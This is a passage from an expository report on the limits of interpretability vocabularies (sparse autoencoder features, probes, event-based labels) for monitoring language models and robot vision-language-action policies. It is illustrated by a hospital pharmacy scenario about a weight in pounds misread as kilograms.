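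In the meantime, the hospital can reasonably use a general dictionary for its assistant's code and spend its pharmacists' time on the clinical notes. If the dictionary lacks concepts, an add-on can be built from public code repositories, which contain far more text than it needs.

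## Robotics: concepts tied to movement and place

The pharmacy's dispenser runs a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. An overseer can check a claim about the model by running it, as with code. But a run takes much longer than a unit test, and a failed run on a real robot can break something.

### How a VLA produces movements

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which already handles pictures and text, and train it to imitate recordings of robots doing tasks. The model cuts each camera image into patches and treats every patch and every piece of the instruction as a token. Its layers process these tokens much as a language model processes text.

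VLAs output movements in different ways. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, uses seven tokens for each action: three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Each token represents one of 256 steps on a scale. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a second network called the action expert. It reads the activations of the vision-language part, or backbone, and produces a series of upcoming movements at once, as continuous numbers. The robot carries out some of them, the camera takes new pictures, and the model runs again.

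A labeller can interpret a feature in a text model by looking at the words it promotes or the passages that activate it. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, argue that neither approach transfers well to VLAs. A feature near the output might promote step 140 on the scale for one rotation, which isn't a usable concept. The recorded moments that activate it most strongly can each show a drawer, a bottle and a half-closed gripper, any of which might be the right label.

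Testing a label is also harder in a VLA. Editing a language model's activations changes the next word, which anyone can read, but the same kind of edit in a VLA shifts a movement slightly, and it may take many more steps to find out whether the arm reaches the drawer.

### Words that still steer a robot

Text vocabularies still have some use here, because the backbone keeps much of what it learned from text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) computed which output tokens are promoted by the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the activations. In π0, the predecessor of π0.5, recognisable patterns among these tokens were about as common as in the vision-language model it came from. Robot training had shifted fewer than a quarter of the neurons to movement.

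They then picked neurons whose promoted words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held them at a fixed strength while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. On average, the hand moved about 28% farther with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, although the model's training had not included explanations of what its movement tokens mean.

The evidence from a real arm is weaker. Steering neurons for "low" made the arm carry a toy closer to the table, but steering neurons for "high" changed little. Neurons for "slow" likewise had more effect than neurons for "fast". In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered movements, and the researchers measured how large the steered ones would have been. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of "slow" neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron for "up" in one task may do something else in another.

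Khan, Boskov and colleagues went further in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* and reused a whole text dictionary. They inserted a ready-made SAE for the language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct at layer 25 of Magma, a robot model built on LLaMA. They compared pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether the gripper should open or close, averaged the differences in feature strengths, and added the result while the model ran. The gripper then spent more time open. Feature 4909 responded most strongly to the difference between the paired scenes.

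This is the closest anyone has come to using a general text dictionary on a robot. However, the researchers found the feature by comparing robot scenes, not by searching labels, and they don't report what it responds to in text. Their result shows that a text model and a robot model can share a direction, but it doesn't show that the same label fits that direction in both. The test also covered only one on-off behaviour in simulation, and steering feature 4909 disturbed many other features.

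A general vocabulary is attractive in robotics because it may include concepts that robot recordings miss. Häon and colleagues chose neurons over SAEs partly because these recordings are scarce and unlikely to cover everything the model retains from its earlier training. If the hospital trained a dictionary only on recordings of its dispenser's normal shifts, the dictionary would probably have a good entry for closing the gripper but none for a person's hand in the drawer.

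Even a good list of concepts may be easier to read from some robot models than from others. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) reports that simple linear methods recover action-relevant features accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA. OpenVLA's activations do hold some such information. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025), probes on these activations partly predicted how the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps, and did so better than probes on the model's input.

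### Labelling features by events

Jin and colleagues replace text with events in the robot's behaviour. They record the path of the hand and approximate it with straight lines, using the fewest points that keep the lines within a chosen distance of the path. A straight movement needs only its two ends. If the dispenser's arm goes down to a drawer, grips a bottle and comes back up, the path has a corner at the bottom, so the method marks the grasp as a key moment. A typical simulated run had four to seven such moments.

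The second step groups similar moments from different runs of the same task by comparing the camera images, the state of the arm and how far the task has progressed. Position alone isn't enough, since the arm may pick up one bottle and put down another in almost the same place. The researchers drop any group that appears in fewer than half the runs and call the rest events.

They then rank the features. For each one, they take its strengths shortly before and after an event, subtract the average, and compare the result with three shapes: a brief spike, a step up and a step down. For example, a feature with strengths 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 around the moment of grasping becomes −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which is a perfect step up. A feature that stays at 5 throughout becomes all zeros and gets no credit, because only changes in strength count.

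Finally, they switch off the best-ranked features one at a time and run the robot. If z is the list of feature strengths for an activation h, and z′ is the same list with one strength set to zero, they use

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

where D is the SAE's decoder. The edit changes only the chosen feature's contribution, so whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce stays in place.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded after the researchers switched off a single feature, averaged over the top few features in each ranking.

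| How they chose the feature | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | π0.5 action expert, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feature switched off | 68.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Response to events | 48.8% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Average strength near events | 63.8% | 94.7% | 0.2% |
| Average strength over the task | 63.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| At random | 68.7% | 95.8% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, ranking features by events identified ones that mattered much more than features chosen for strength alone. The ranking made little difference in π0.5, where no single backbone feature was essential but removing almost any strong feature from the action expert stopped the robot.

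Even on OpenVLA, a label taken from the event would be too specific. Switching off a feature chosen for one task harmed performance on other tasks nearly as much, so these features probably relate to handling objects in general. Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model write short descriptions of OpenVLA's events, but they acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

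Success rates can also fail to show what a feature does. In the action expert, amplifying one feature to 1.5 times its usual strength made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and another feature added 7.2 cm on a second task. The robot still succeeded in all 50 of these runs. The first feature came from the random sample, so the event ranking had missed it.

The method misses any event that doesn't change the hand's path. If a bottle slips out of the gripper and the arm continues to the tray, the method may not mark the slip as a key moment, even though it is the event a pharmacist would most want to know about.

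### When a good reconstruction stops the robot

Jin and colleagues also ran both models with the dictionary's reconstructions in place, one layer at a time, and counted how often the robot still completed its task:

| Model and layer | Variance explained | Normal success | Success with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
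| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

The dictionary with the highest variance explained in the table left the robot unable to do anything. Variance explained was already a poor guide to rare concepts in text, and here it did not predict whether the robot could do even the most ordinary task.

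Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models output movements. A small error in OpenVLA's activations can push a token from one of its 256 steps to another. A run of 200 actions has 1,400 tokens, so if the reconstruction changed just one token in a thousand at random, only about a quarter of runs would be free of errors. Errors also led to more errors. In most failed runs the arm almost stopped moving, so the camera kept sending the same picture and the model kept giving the same answer. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, so a slightly wrong activation gives a slightly wrong movement.

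This test is most useful for ruling out a dictionary as a complete description of what the robot is doing. A dictionary can pass despite gaps in its coverage, for example if it has no feature for a jammed drawer and no drawer jams during the runs. A dictionary that fails may still have useful features for someone who only wants to read them, without putting the reconstructions back into the model.

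*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) shows that a small change in how an SAE is applied can sharply reduce a VLA's success rate. The researchers trained over 520 SAEs on five VLAs and found features for 79 named concepts, covering motions, objects and spatial relations. π0.5's action expert works on 50 action tokens, which represent successive steps of the coming movement. When the researchers averaged the activations over these tokens before applying the SAE, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAE still explained more than 95% of the variance.

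If the dispenser's gripper should stay open for 30 steps and closed for the next 20, averaging makes all 50 tokens encode the same information, roughly "40% closed". The tokens no longer show when the gripper should close.

This doesn't hold for every robot. Averaging was almost as harmful on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, but it made no difference on SmolVLA and raised success on X-VLA from 51% to 80%. When Grant and colleagues changed how they put the reconstruction back into the model, the collapse on OpenVLA-OFT also disappeared. A hospital that buys a different dispenser therefore can't assume that the old method of training a dictionary will work.

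### An object or the place where it stood

Suppose amoxicillin is in drawer 4 in every recording of the dispenser. A feature that is active whenever the arm heads for drawer 4 will look exactly like an amoxicillin feature. Grant and colleagues search for the features of a concept with

score = d × frequency

where d is the standardised difference in a feature's strength between tasks with and without the concept, and frequency is how often the feature is among the most active. "Amoxicillin" and "drawer 4" pick out the same recordings, so every feature gets the same score for both. More recordings of the same kind won't help, and neither will a better formula, since the two concepts never come apart in the data.

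Somebody has to move the medicine. If technicians swap amoxicillin with the ibuprofen in drawer 7 for a few runs, the two explanations predict different things:

| What the arm picks up | If the feature means amoxicillin | If the feature means drawer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin from drawer 4 | Active | Active |
| Amoxicillin from drawer 7 | Active | Inactive |
| Ibuprofen from drawer 4 | Inactive | Active |
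| Ibuprofen from drawer 7 | Inactive | Inactive |

To test what a robot model's activations represent, Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then ran the model in a different scene with a different instruction, overwriting its activations with the recorded ones at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's movements resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the new one. It completed the new task in only 2.6% of episodes. The effect was much weaker in two of the other models, at 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5.

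Grant and colleagues repeated this with π0.5 on a real arm, moving the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording. The arm went to the old position, closed its gripper on whatever was there, including the wrong block or empty air, and released at the recorded position in 50 of 50 runs. They conclude that the activations encode a movement tied to workspace coordinates and do not reflect any understanding of the visible scene.

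That conclusion is probably too strong for the robot as a whole. The transplant overwrites the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action tokens, so the current image can have very little effect on the movement. Without the transplant, the same model went to the block's new position. The experiment is good evidence that these late activations represent a path to a place, but it can't show that the model ignores objects when its activations aren't overwritten.

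There is separate evidence that robots rely too heavily on where objects are placed. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects slightly cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero on every LIBERO task, and π0.5's to at most 38%. This is a reason to suspect that a feature labelled "bowl" using the standard LIBERO scenes tracks the bowl's usual position instead, though success rates don't show what happens inside the models.

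If a technician restocks the pharmacy's drawers in a different order, a feature labelled "amoxicillin" could be active while the arm picks up ibuprofen. The log would then wrongly show that the arm had picked up the right medicine.

A robot model can also represent an instruction correctly and still not follow it. Probes on the late layers identified the type of prompt each model had received, such as normal, negated or empty, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. An overseer who sees that the model represents "do not open drawer 4" therefore still doesn't know whether the arm will open it.

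The object and its location may be easier to separate at different layers. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments on the open model MolmoAct2, with two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers kept the images and instruction the same and redirected the predicted reach from one object to the other by editing features in any of three places: the object's name at layer 3, the image tokens at layer 7, or the token that leads to the action at layer 23. On new scenes, small groups of SAE features reproduced 82%, 97% and 98%, respectively, of the effect of replacing the activations outright.

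A monitor could read the medicine's name from an early layer and the arm's destination from a late one, then stop the arm if the stock list shows that medicine in a different drawer. The two readings need different labels because "amoxicillin" may be a different concept at layer 3 than at layer 23.

Location is also awkward for an SAE because a position takes several numbers to describe, while each SAE feature has a single strength. The SAEs in this study covered the range of hand positions with many features, each responsible for one region, much as they covered curves in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers' alternative gives every feature a small block of directions:

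contribution = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + u₃d₃

The overall size of the three strengths (u₁, u₂, u₃) shows whether the feature is present, and their individual values show where the activation lies within the feature's range. One entry, "hand position", can then replace a long list of regions.

The blocks shorten the vocabulary, but they don't make every edit smaller. In the test on image tokens, the researchers needed about 20 blocks, or 61 numbers, to reproduce 85% of the effect. With ordinary SAE features, about 36 numbers reproduced 97%. The main advantage of blocks is therefore that a person can read them more easily.

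### General features and memorised ones

A vocabulary for robots is more useful if its entries work in new scenes. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, divide features into general ones, which respond to the same kind of event in many settings, and memorised ones, which respond to a particular scene or recording. A general feature typically turns on briefly several times in an episode, and does so in many episodes. A memorised one tends to stay on for much of an episode and appears in few episodes.

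The researchers labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets and trained a simple classifier on four such statistics. They then applied it to all the active features in the backbones.

| Model | Robot data | General features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO Goal | 42 of 9,389 (0.4%) |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 188 of 7,175 (2.6%) |
| π0.5 | DROID | 719 of 6,649 (10.8%) |

DROID is a much more varied collection of real recordings, with 1,545 different tasks. Swann and colleagues conclude that broader data leads to more general features. That seems likely, but these percentages measure it only roughly, because LIBERO and DROID have separate classifiers. For example, a feature might turn on once per episode, in half of all episodes, for a tenth of the episode and with a peak strength of 0.5. With the published weights, the LIBERO classifier gives that feature a 23% chance of being general,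 while the DROID classifier gives it 55%. The robot model and the dictionary's training data also both differ between LIBERO and DROID, so we can't tell from this comparison which made the difference.

One general feature is active when the hand is lined up above an object, before the grasp. When the researchers added this feature's direction throughout a run, the robot approached the object and hovered over it without picking it up. Another is active while the robot carries something to its destination. Adding it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Each feature had the same effect on three different tasks, which is good evidence that at least some robot concepts aren't specific to a single scene.

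Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) extend the same statistics to seven robot models in *Beyond Task Success*. They train separate dictionaries for each model but sort all the features into the same three groups: memorised features, features that react to the present, and features that predict what comes next. The same categories can therefore describe all seven models, even though the models' features differ.

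In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding that nearly everything is memorised. Swann and colleagues had averaged the activations of all tokens in a camera frame and asked people to name the features. On their project page, they defend the time step as the natural unit for robot data. Ahmed and colleagues think averaging hides general features, so they train an SAE on individual tokens and name the features by a fixed rule.

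The method starts from a list of concepts, such as "object grasped" or "gripper closes next". A feature gets the name of a concept if its precision and recall for that concept both reach a set minimum. The name counts only if it passes again on new episodes, with a precision of at least 0.9. On OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task that was not used to train the SAE or to name the features. Some names for states and some for decisions passed this second test, but individual neurons, random directions and the dictionary of an untrained model produced none that did.

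Running the robot confirmed many of the features' names. For 12 of 14 directions of movement, OpenVLA's arm moved in the named direction on at least 92% of steps when the researchers held the matching feature at a high strength, compared with at most 25% before.

π0.5 gave a stranger result. Strengthening the feature for moving in the positive x direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, so the arm went the opposite way. The name correctly predicts what the arm will do when nobody interferes, and an engineer who used it as a control would drive the arm into the wall. A label for a robot feature should therefore state which of the two tests it has passed.

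Named features can also make an alarm easier to understand. Suppose the dispenser's gripper closes just short of a bottle. If "gripper closes next" is active but "gripper near bottle" never was, the model triggered the closing too early, and an engineer should investigate that before checking the camera. In simulation, an alarm built on named features detected π0.5's failures about as well as one that used all the activations, with half as many false alarms (AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.988, respectively). On a real robot, neither of the main alarms was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt within about two seconds.

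Identifying the type of failure worked much less well. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the named features but put only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures in the right category. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their list, which covers too few phases of a task to tell the failures apart. For the dispenser, the list would need entries such as "bottle slipping" and "two bottles in the gripper". The hospital would also need recordings of these events, which are very rare when a dispenser works well.

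## What is missed where fields meet

A weight in pounds passes through all three fields, and the pharmacy's program treats it as kilograms. An overseer could describe each stage correctly in a vocabulary made for that stage and still miss the error, because a weight in pounds is normal in a note, a calculation in kilograms is normal in a program, and the dispenser did as instructed.

### One feature, several meanings

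Programmers often use "lb" as short for "lower bound". If a feature responds to "lb", someone labeling it from examples in clinical notes will call it "weight in pounds", while someone working from code will call it "bottom of a range".

This is the interpretability illusion that Anwar and colleagues describe. It comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, who studied an early Google language model. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four corpora and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. Neuron 221 seemed to mean something different each time:

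| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences for neuron 221 had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They report an event on a stated date |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object, such as a business card |

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across the four corpora, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

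Two people read each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw. Both readers saw a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction for anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the corpora. Each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to have similar meanings. The sentences farthest along a direction will therefore resemble one another, but which sentences those are depends on the corpus. Some directions do keep a meaning. For 23–30% of word–neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent within one corpus as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern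 in all four corpora, and the words involved were mostly common ones like "can" and "is".

The same thing happens with images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in a model that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They labelled each neuron twice, using two different sets of images in which people had marked the objects. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" using one set and "horse" using the other. A neuron could respond to both concepts, but the label from one set usually scored below the threshold for a match on the other.

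SAEs reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) lists the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech, such as nouns and verbs. About 38% of the model's own top neurons were on every list, compared with about 18% of the top features in an SAE with 16,000 features and a smaller share in one with 65,000.

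Some mixing of concepts may be unavoidable. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), an SAE of limited size reconstructs its data better if it uses a single feature for concepts that often occur together. In a children's clinic, nearly every weight in pounds belongs to a child, so an SAE trained on the clinic's notes might have one feature for both "pounds" and "child". That feature could also be active on a note that gives an adult's weight in pounds, and the overseer would read it as "child". An SAE trained on code would mix pounds with something else, perhaps conversion functions.

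A feature can also be close to a human concept without matching it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for features that detect a word's first letter in 36 SAEs for the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Only 5% of the matches between features and letters were close. The feature matched to "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", which look like names from a program. A written rule for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

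To find such features, the overseer can write one label for each feature from notes and another from programs, then score both labels on both kinds of text. Suppose "weight in pounds" has an F1 of 0.94 on notes and 0.05 on programs, while "lower bound" scores low on notes and high on programs. The overseer should then keep both labels and display the one that fits the text's field. Even within medicine, labels in the Doctolib study lost up to about half of their predictive strength on other collections, so the gap between notes and code could well be larger.

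Sentence pairs make a more precise test. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests whether an SAE's features distinguish a word's different meanings in context. The pharmacy could write pairs in which "lb" means pounds in one text and lower bound in the other. It should include program comments that quote a doctor's note, because the field alone doesn't determine what "lb" means there.

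### One concept, several features

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the reverse. For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "bag", they learned one direction from each image set, much as one trains a probe. The directions worked reasonably well on the images they came from, with an average AUC above 0.85. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, close to the zero expected if they were unrelated.

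Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the image sets are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in one set and 0.5% in the other. A low cosine is a reason not to assume that the directions are interchangeable, but it doesn't prove that a direction would fail on the other set, since two classifiers can recognise a dog by different clues. Wendlinger and colleagues' security directions for Python and C++ agreed far better, perhaps because pairing vulnerable programs with their repaired versions removes most of the irrelevant clues.

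For SAE features, the most direct evidence comes from Heindrich and colleagues, whose five datasets each have answerable and unanswerable questions:

| Dataset | An unanswerable case |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | The same, in a similar style |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question comes with the wrong passage |
| Equations | The question asks for n × t, but t has no value |
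| Celebrities | The question asks for the age of an invented person |

Some pharmacy errors closely resemble programming errors. A note may leave out the unit, a program may use a variable nobody defined, and an order may name a drug that doesn't exist. An overseer would like a single "missing information" alarm for all of these.

Heindrich and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 and general Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 131,000 features. They used 2,000 SQuAD questions to find the single features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions and to train ordinary probes, then applied both to the other datasets. On new SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%.

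On the other datasets, the features' performance ranged from almost random to better than the probes'. In layer 31, several features and the probe worked well on equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and some beat it on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference, so the kind of question mattered much more than the phrasing.

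The dictionary did have good features for the other datasets. When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature that was more than 80% accurate on its own. In layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those found on SQuAD. An overseer who tested only the SQuAD features could therefore conclude that the dictionary lacked the concept, when it had other features for it.

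Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single feature on the other datasets. Using BoolQ instead of SQuAD to choose features could make the results much worse on every other dataset. The probes were also unreliable, since their accuracy on unfamiliar datasets varied strongly with which SQuAD questions the researchers trained them on.

One objection is that these datasets may not share a concept. Recognising that a variable has no value and recognising that a name isn't famous could be separate abilities that people happen to describe with the same word. The study can't rule this out, and it covers only one concept in one family of models. The consequence for the hospital is much the same either way, because an alarm built on notes may not go off when the program has an undefined variable.

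The hospital can choose the feature using notes and test it on programs, then repeat the search using programs and compare the two scores. If the feature from the notes fails but the second search finds one that works, the vocabulary covers the concept under a different feature, and the alarm should monitor both. If neither search finds a feature that works on programs, a probe trained on programs can help show whether the vocabulary is at fault.

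Searching the labels cannot replace this. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines labels that people wrote for features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M and finds the same short label on many distinct features, including features in different layers. A search by label would therefore mix features that respond to different things.

### Concepts that exist only in combination

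The dose in the pharmacy depends on two facts, one in the note and one in the program:

| Weight in the note | Program converts from pounds | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds | Yes | Correct |
| Pounds | No | More than twice the right dose |
| Kilograms | Yes | Less than half the right dose |
| Kilograms | No | Correct |

Neither fact is a fault by itself, so a complete list of faults in notes and a complete list of faults in programs could both omit this one. The overseer has to know that the dose is wrong when exactly one of the two features is active.

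Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a theorem about when a rule like this carries over to a new setting. Let f be the true rule and h a rule that someone has fitted to examples, and let each depend on at most k of the n available features. The number of training examples, m, must satisfy

m ≥ C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant and d measures how flexible the permitted rules are. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted rule h that fits all the examples will be wrong in at most a share ε of new cases. This holds in any new setting where the features that f or h uses have the same joint distribution as before. All the other features can change completely.

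The dictionary's size, n, has little effect on the number of examples needed because it appears only inside a logarithm. For rules about two yes-or-no features, d is at most 4, so choosing from a million features instead of 16,000 requires only about a third more examples.

How often features occur together matters a great deal. Suppose 10% of the orders at one clinic use pounds, and the program converts exactly those. No dose is wrong, so the rule "never raise an alarm" fits every example. At a second clinic, 10% of the orders also use pounds, but the program converts a different 10%. Each feature is as common as before, so an overseer who compared the clinics one feature at a time would see no difference, but 20% of the doses are now wrong and the rule misses all of them.

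A second version of the theorem allows the settings to differ, as long as they overlap. It requires a number r such that any combination of the relevant features that makes up at least a share ε of the new cases was at least r times as common in training. The required number of examples grows slightly faster than 1/r. If pounds without a conversion made up 0.1% of the training orders and 10% of the new ones, r could be at most 0.01, and the hospital would need more than a hundred times as many examples. If the combination never occurred in training, r would be zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

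Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the theorem with US census data. They trained classifiers to predict which Californians earn more than $50,000 and tested them in Texas. Classifiers using about 100 columns of data were 87.5% accurate on Californians not in the training data and 86.8% accurate on Texans. With about 700 columns, accuracy was 87.6% in California but 77.3% in Texas, so testing only on Californians would not have revealed the drop. The researchers note that they compared the columns only one at a time, so the experiment doesn't verify the theorem's condition.

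Heindrich and colleagues found mixed results on whether single SAE features transfer better than probes, although the theorem, which favours short rules, suggests they might. The reason may be that the theorem assumes one fixed rule, written in the same features, is true in both settings. That assumption fails if a feature means "pounds" in notes and "lower bound" in programs, or if the concept moves to another feature. The overseer also rarely knows which features the true rule uses, which makes the assumption hard to check.

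An SAE may also misidentify familiar concepts when they occur in a new combination. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this with known concepts by leaving certain pairs out of the training data. For example, the data might include A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The SAE identified the active concepts less accurately on the unfamiliar pairs. Ordinary probes can fail too, because when a model packs more concepts into its activations than they have dimensions, a straight boundary between concepts can become curved.

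Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the main problem was the SAE's dictionary, the set of feature directions it had learned. They replaced the encoder, which applies one fixed formula to every input, with a slower method that keeps the usual loss but searches for the best feature strengths for each activation separately. This method identified the concepts in new combinations almost perfectly when it used the true feature directions, but it didn't close the gap when it used the SAE's dictionary. The hospital therefore can't count on a better encoding method to fix an old dictionary. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the slower method with its own dictionary outperformed TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, but those were standard classification tasks and did not test new combinations.

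Zhang and colleagues found a more encouraging result with images. They trained SAEs on the vision model DINOv3's activations for nine kinds of object and left out a tenth, a fish called the tench. They looked for groups of features that were all active on tench images. For a TopK SAE, the best F1 fell from 0.98 with tench in the training data to 0.80 without it. For an SAE with the ordinary sparsity penalty, it fell from 0.87 to 0.74.

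A concept without its own entry can therefore still be partly detected through other entries. But the group of features in the ordinary SAE had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of only 0.61, so if an alarm were built on it, nearly all of its alerts would be correct, but it would miss about four in ten cases. The tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the rest, and a rare drug that resembles a common one would probably be harder.

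The labels of two features don't reliably show what their combination means. Zhang and colleagues examined the inputs on which two Gemma-2-2B features were both active, and a simple rule described 31% of these overlaps well. One feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete", a concept that neither label suggests. Some other overlaps had no apparent meaning, even though the two features occurred together 18 times as often as chance would predict. Where one feature was active and the other wasn't, a simple rule worked in only 1–4% of cases. The pharmacy overdose is a combination of this second kind, with pounds present and a conversion absent, so an auditor is unlikely to find it by browsing. An alarm can still detect the combination from two good features if someone has thought to pair them.

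One way to discover such pairs is to record which features usually occur together. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this for a biology textbook with general Gemma Scope dictionaries. They measured how closely two features a and b are linked by

J = C_ab / (C_a + C_b − C_ab)

where C_a and C_b count the passages that contain each feature, and C_ab counts those that contain both. The resulting map roughly reproduced the book's chapters and showed features that connect neighbouring topics.

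The hospital could count whole orders instead of passages, joining each order's note with its program. Suppose 1,000 orders include 100 whose notes use pounds, 95 whose programs convert, and 93 with both. J is then 93/102, or 0.91, which is a very strong link. Seven orders use pounds without a conversion, and two have a conversion without pounds. A pharmacist could check those nine by hand, even if nobody had written a rule about units.

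However, Winnicki and colleagues first compared the book with history and geology textbooks and removed features that weren't distinctive of biology. This makes a map of biology easier to read, but the same filter would be wrong for the pharmacy. Features for units, quantities and missing values are useful in both clinical notes and programs, so keeping only features distinctive of each field could remove them from both lists. Neighbouring chapters of one textbook are also much closer to each other than a clinical note is to a program.

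The hospital can test whether the features still work in new combinations by writing orders for all four rows of the dose table. It should choose its features for "pounds" and "conversion" using three of the rows, then check that it reads both correctly in the fourth. The held-back row should be pounds without a conversion, because ordinary records will contain few examples of it.

### Following one error through three stages

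Suppose, purely for illustration, that the vocabularies can express what matters about an error 90% of the time in the note, 80% of the time in the program and 70% of the time in the dispenser. If misses at the three stages are independent, the overseer can follow an error from start to finish in

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

or about half of cases, although no single stage has a coverage below 70%. The chance that an error is invisible at every stage is only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%. But seeing one stage isn't enough to explain a misread weight. An overseer who sees only that the dispenser is counting out 600 milligrams has no reason to stop it.

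The overseer's misses at different stages are unlikely to be independent. The assistant uses the same model to read the note and to write the program, and the hospital may use one general dictionary for both. If pounds appear too rarely to have a feature in that dictionary, the overseer will miss them at both stages. The same pharmacists may also have written all the lists of concepts and left the same things out of each. Separate specialist vocabularies could make the misses less likely to coincide, because clinical errors would be easier to see in the notes than in the code, while the opposite would be true of programming errors.

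The three coverages alone leave a wide range of possibilities:

| How the misses fall | Followed through all three stages | Missed at every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 50.4% | 0.6% |
| On the same errors as far as possible | 70% | 10% |
| On different errors as far as possible | 40% | 0% |

Overlapping misses make the first figure look better and the second much worse. A hospital that mainly wants to explain accidents might accept the middle row, since it could trace 70% of them. One that relies on at least one alarm going off should prefer the bottom row, where every error is visible in at least two stages.

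The calculation also overstates the chance of following the error, because it assumes that the overseer can connect what the stages show. The overseer has to recognise that "weight: 40 lb" in the note, a variable called "w" in the program and 600 milligrams in the dispenser all belong to the same order. If the overseer makes each of these two connections correctly 90% of the time, again independently, the chance of following the error falls from 50% to 41%. The second connection, to the dispenser's separate model, needs a label that means the same thing in both models, but a feature labelled "amoxicillin" in the dispenser's model may actually track a drawer.

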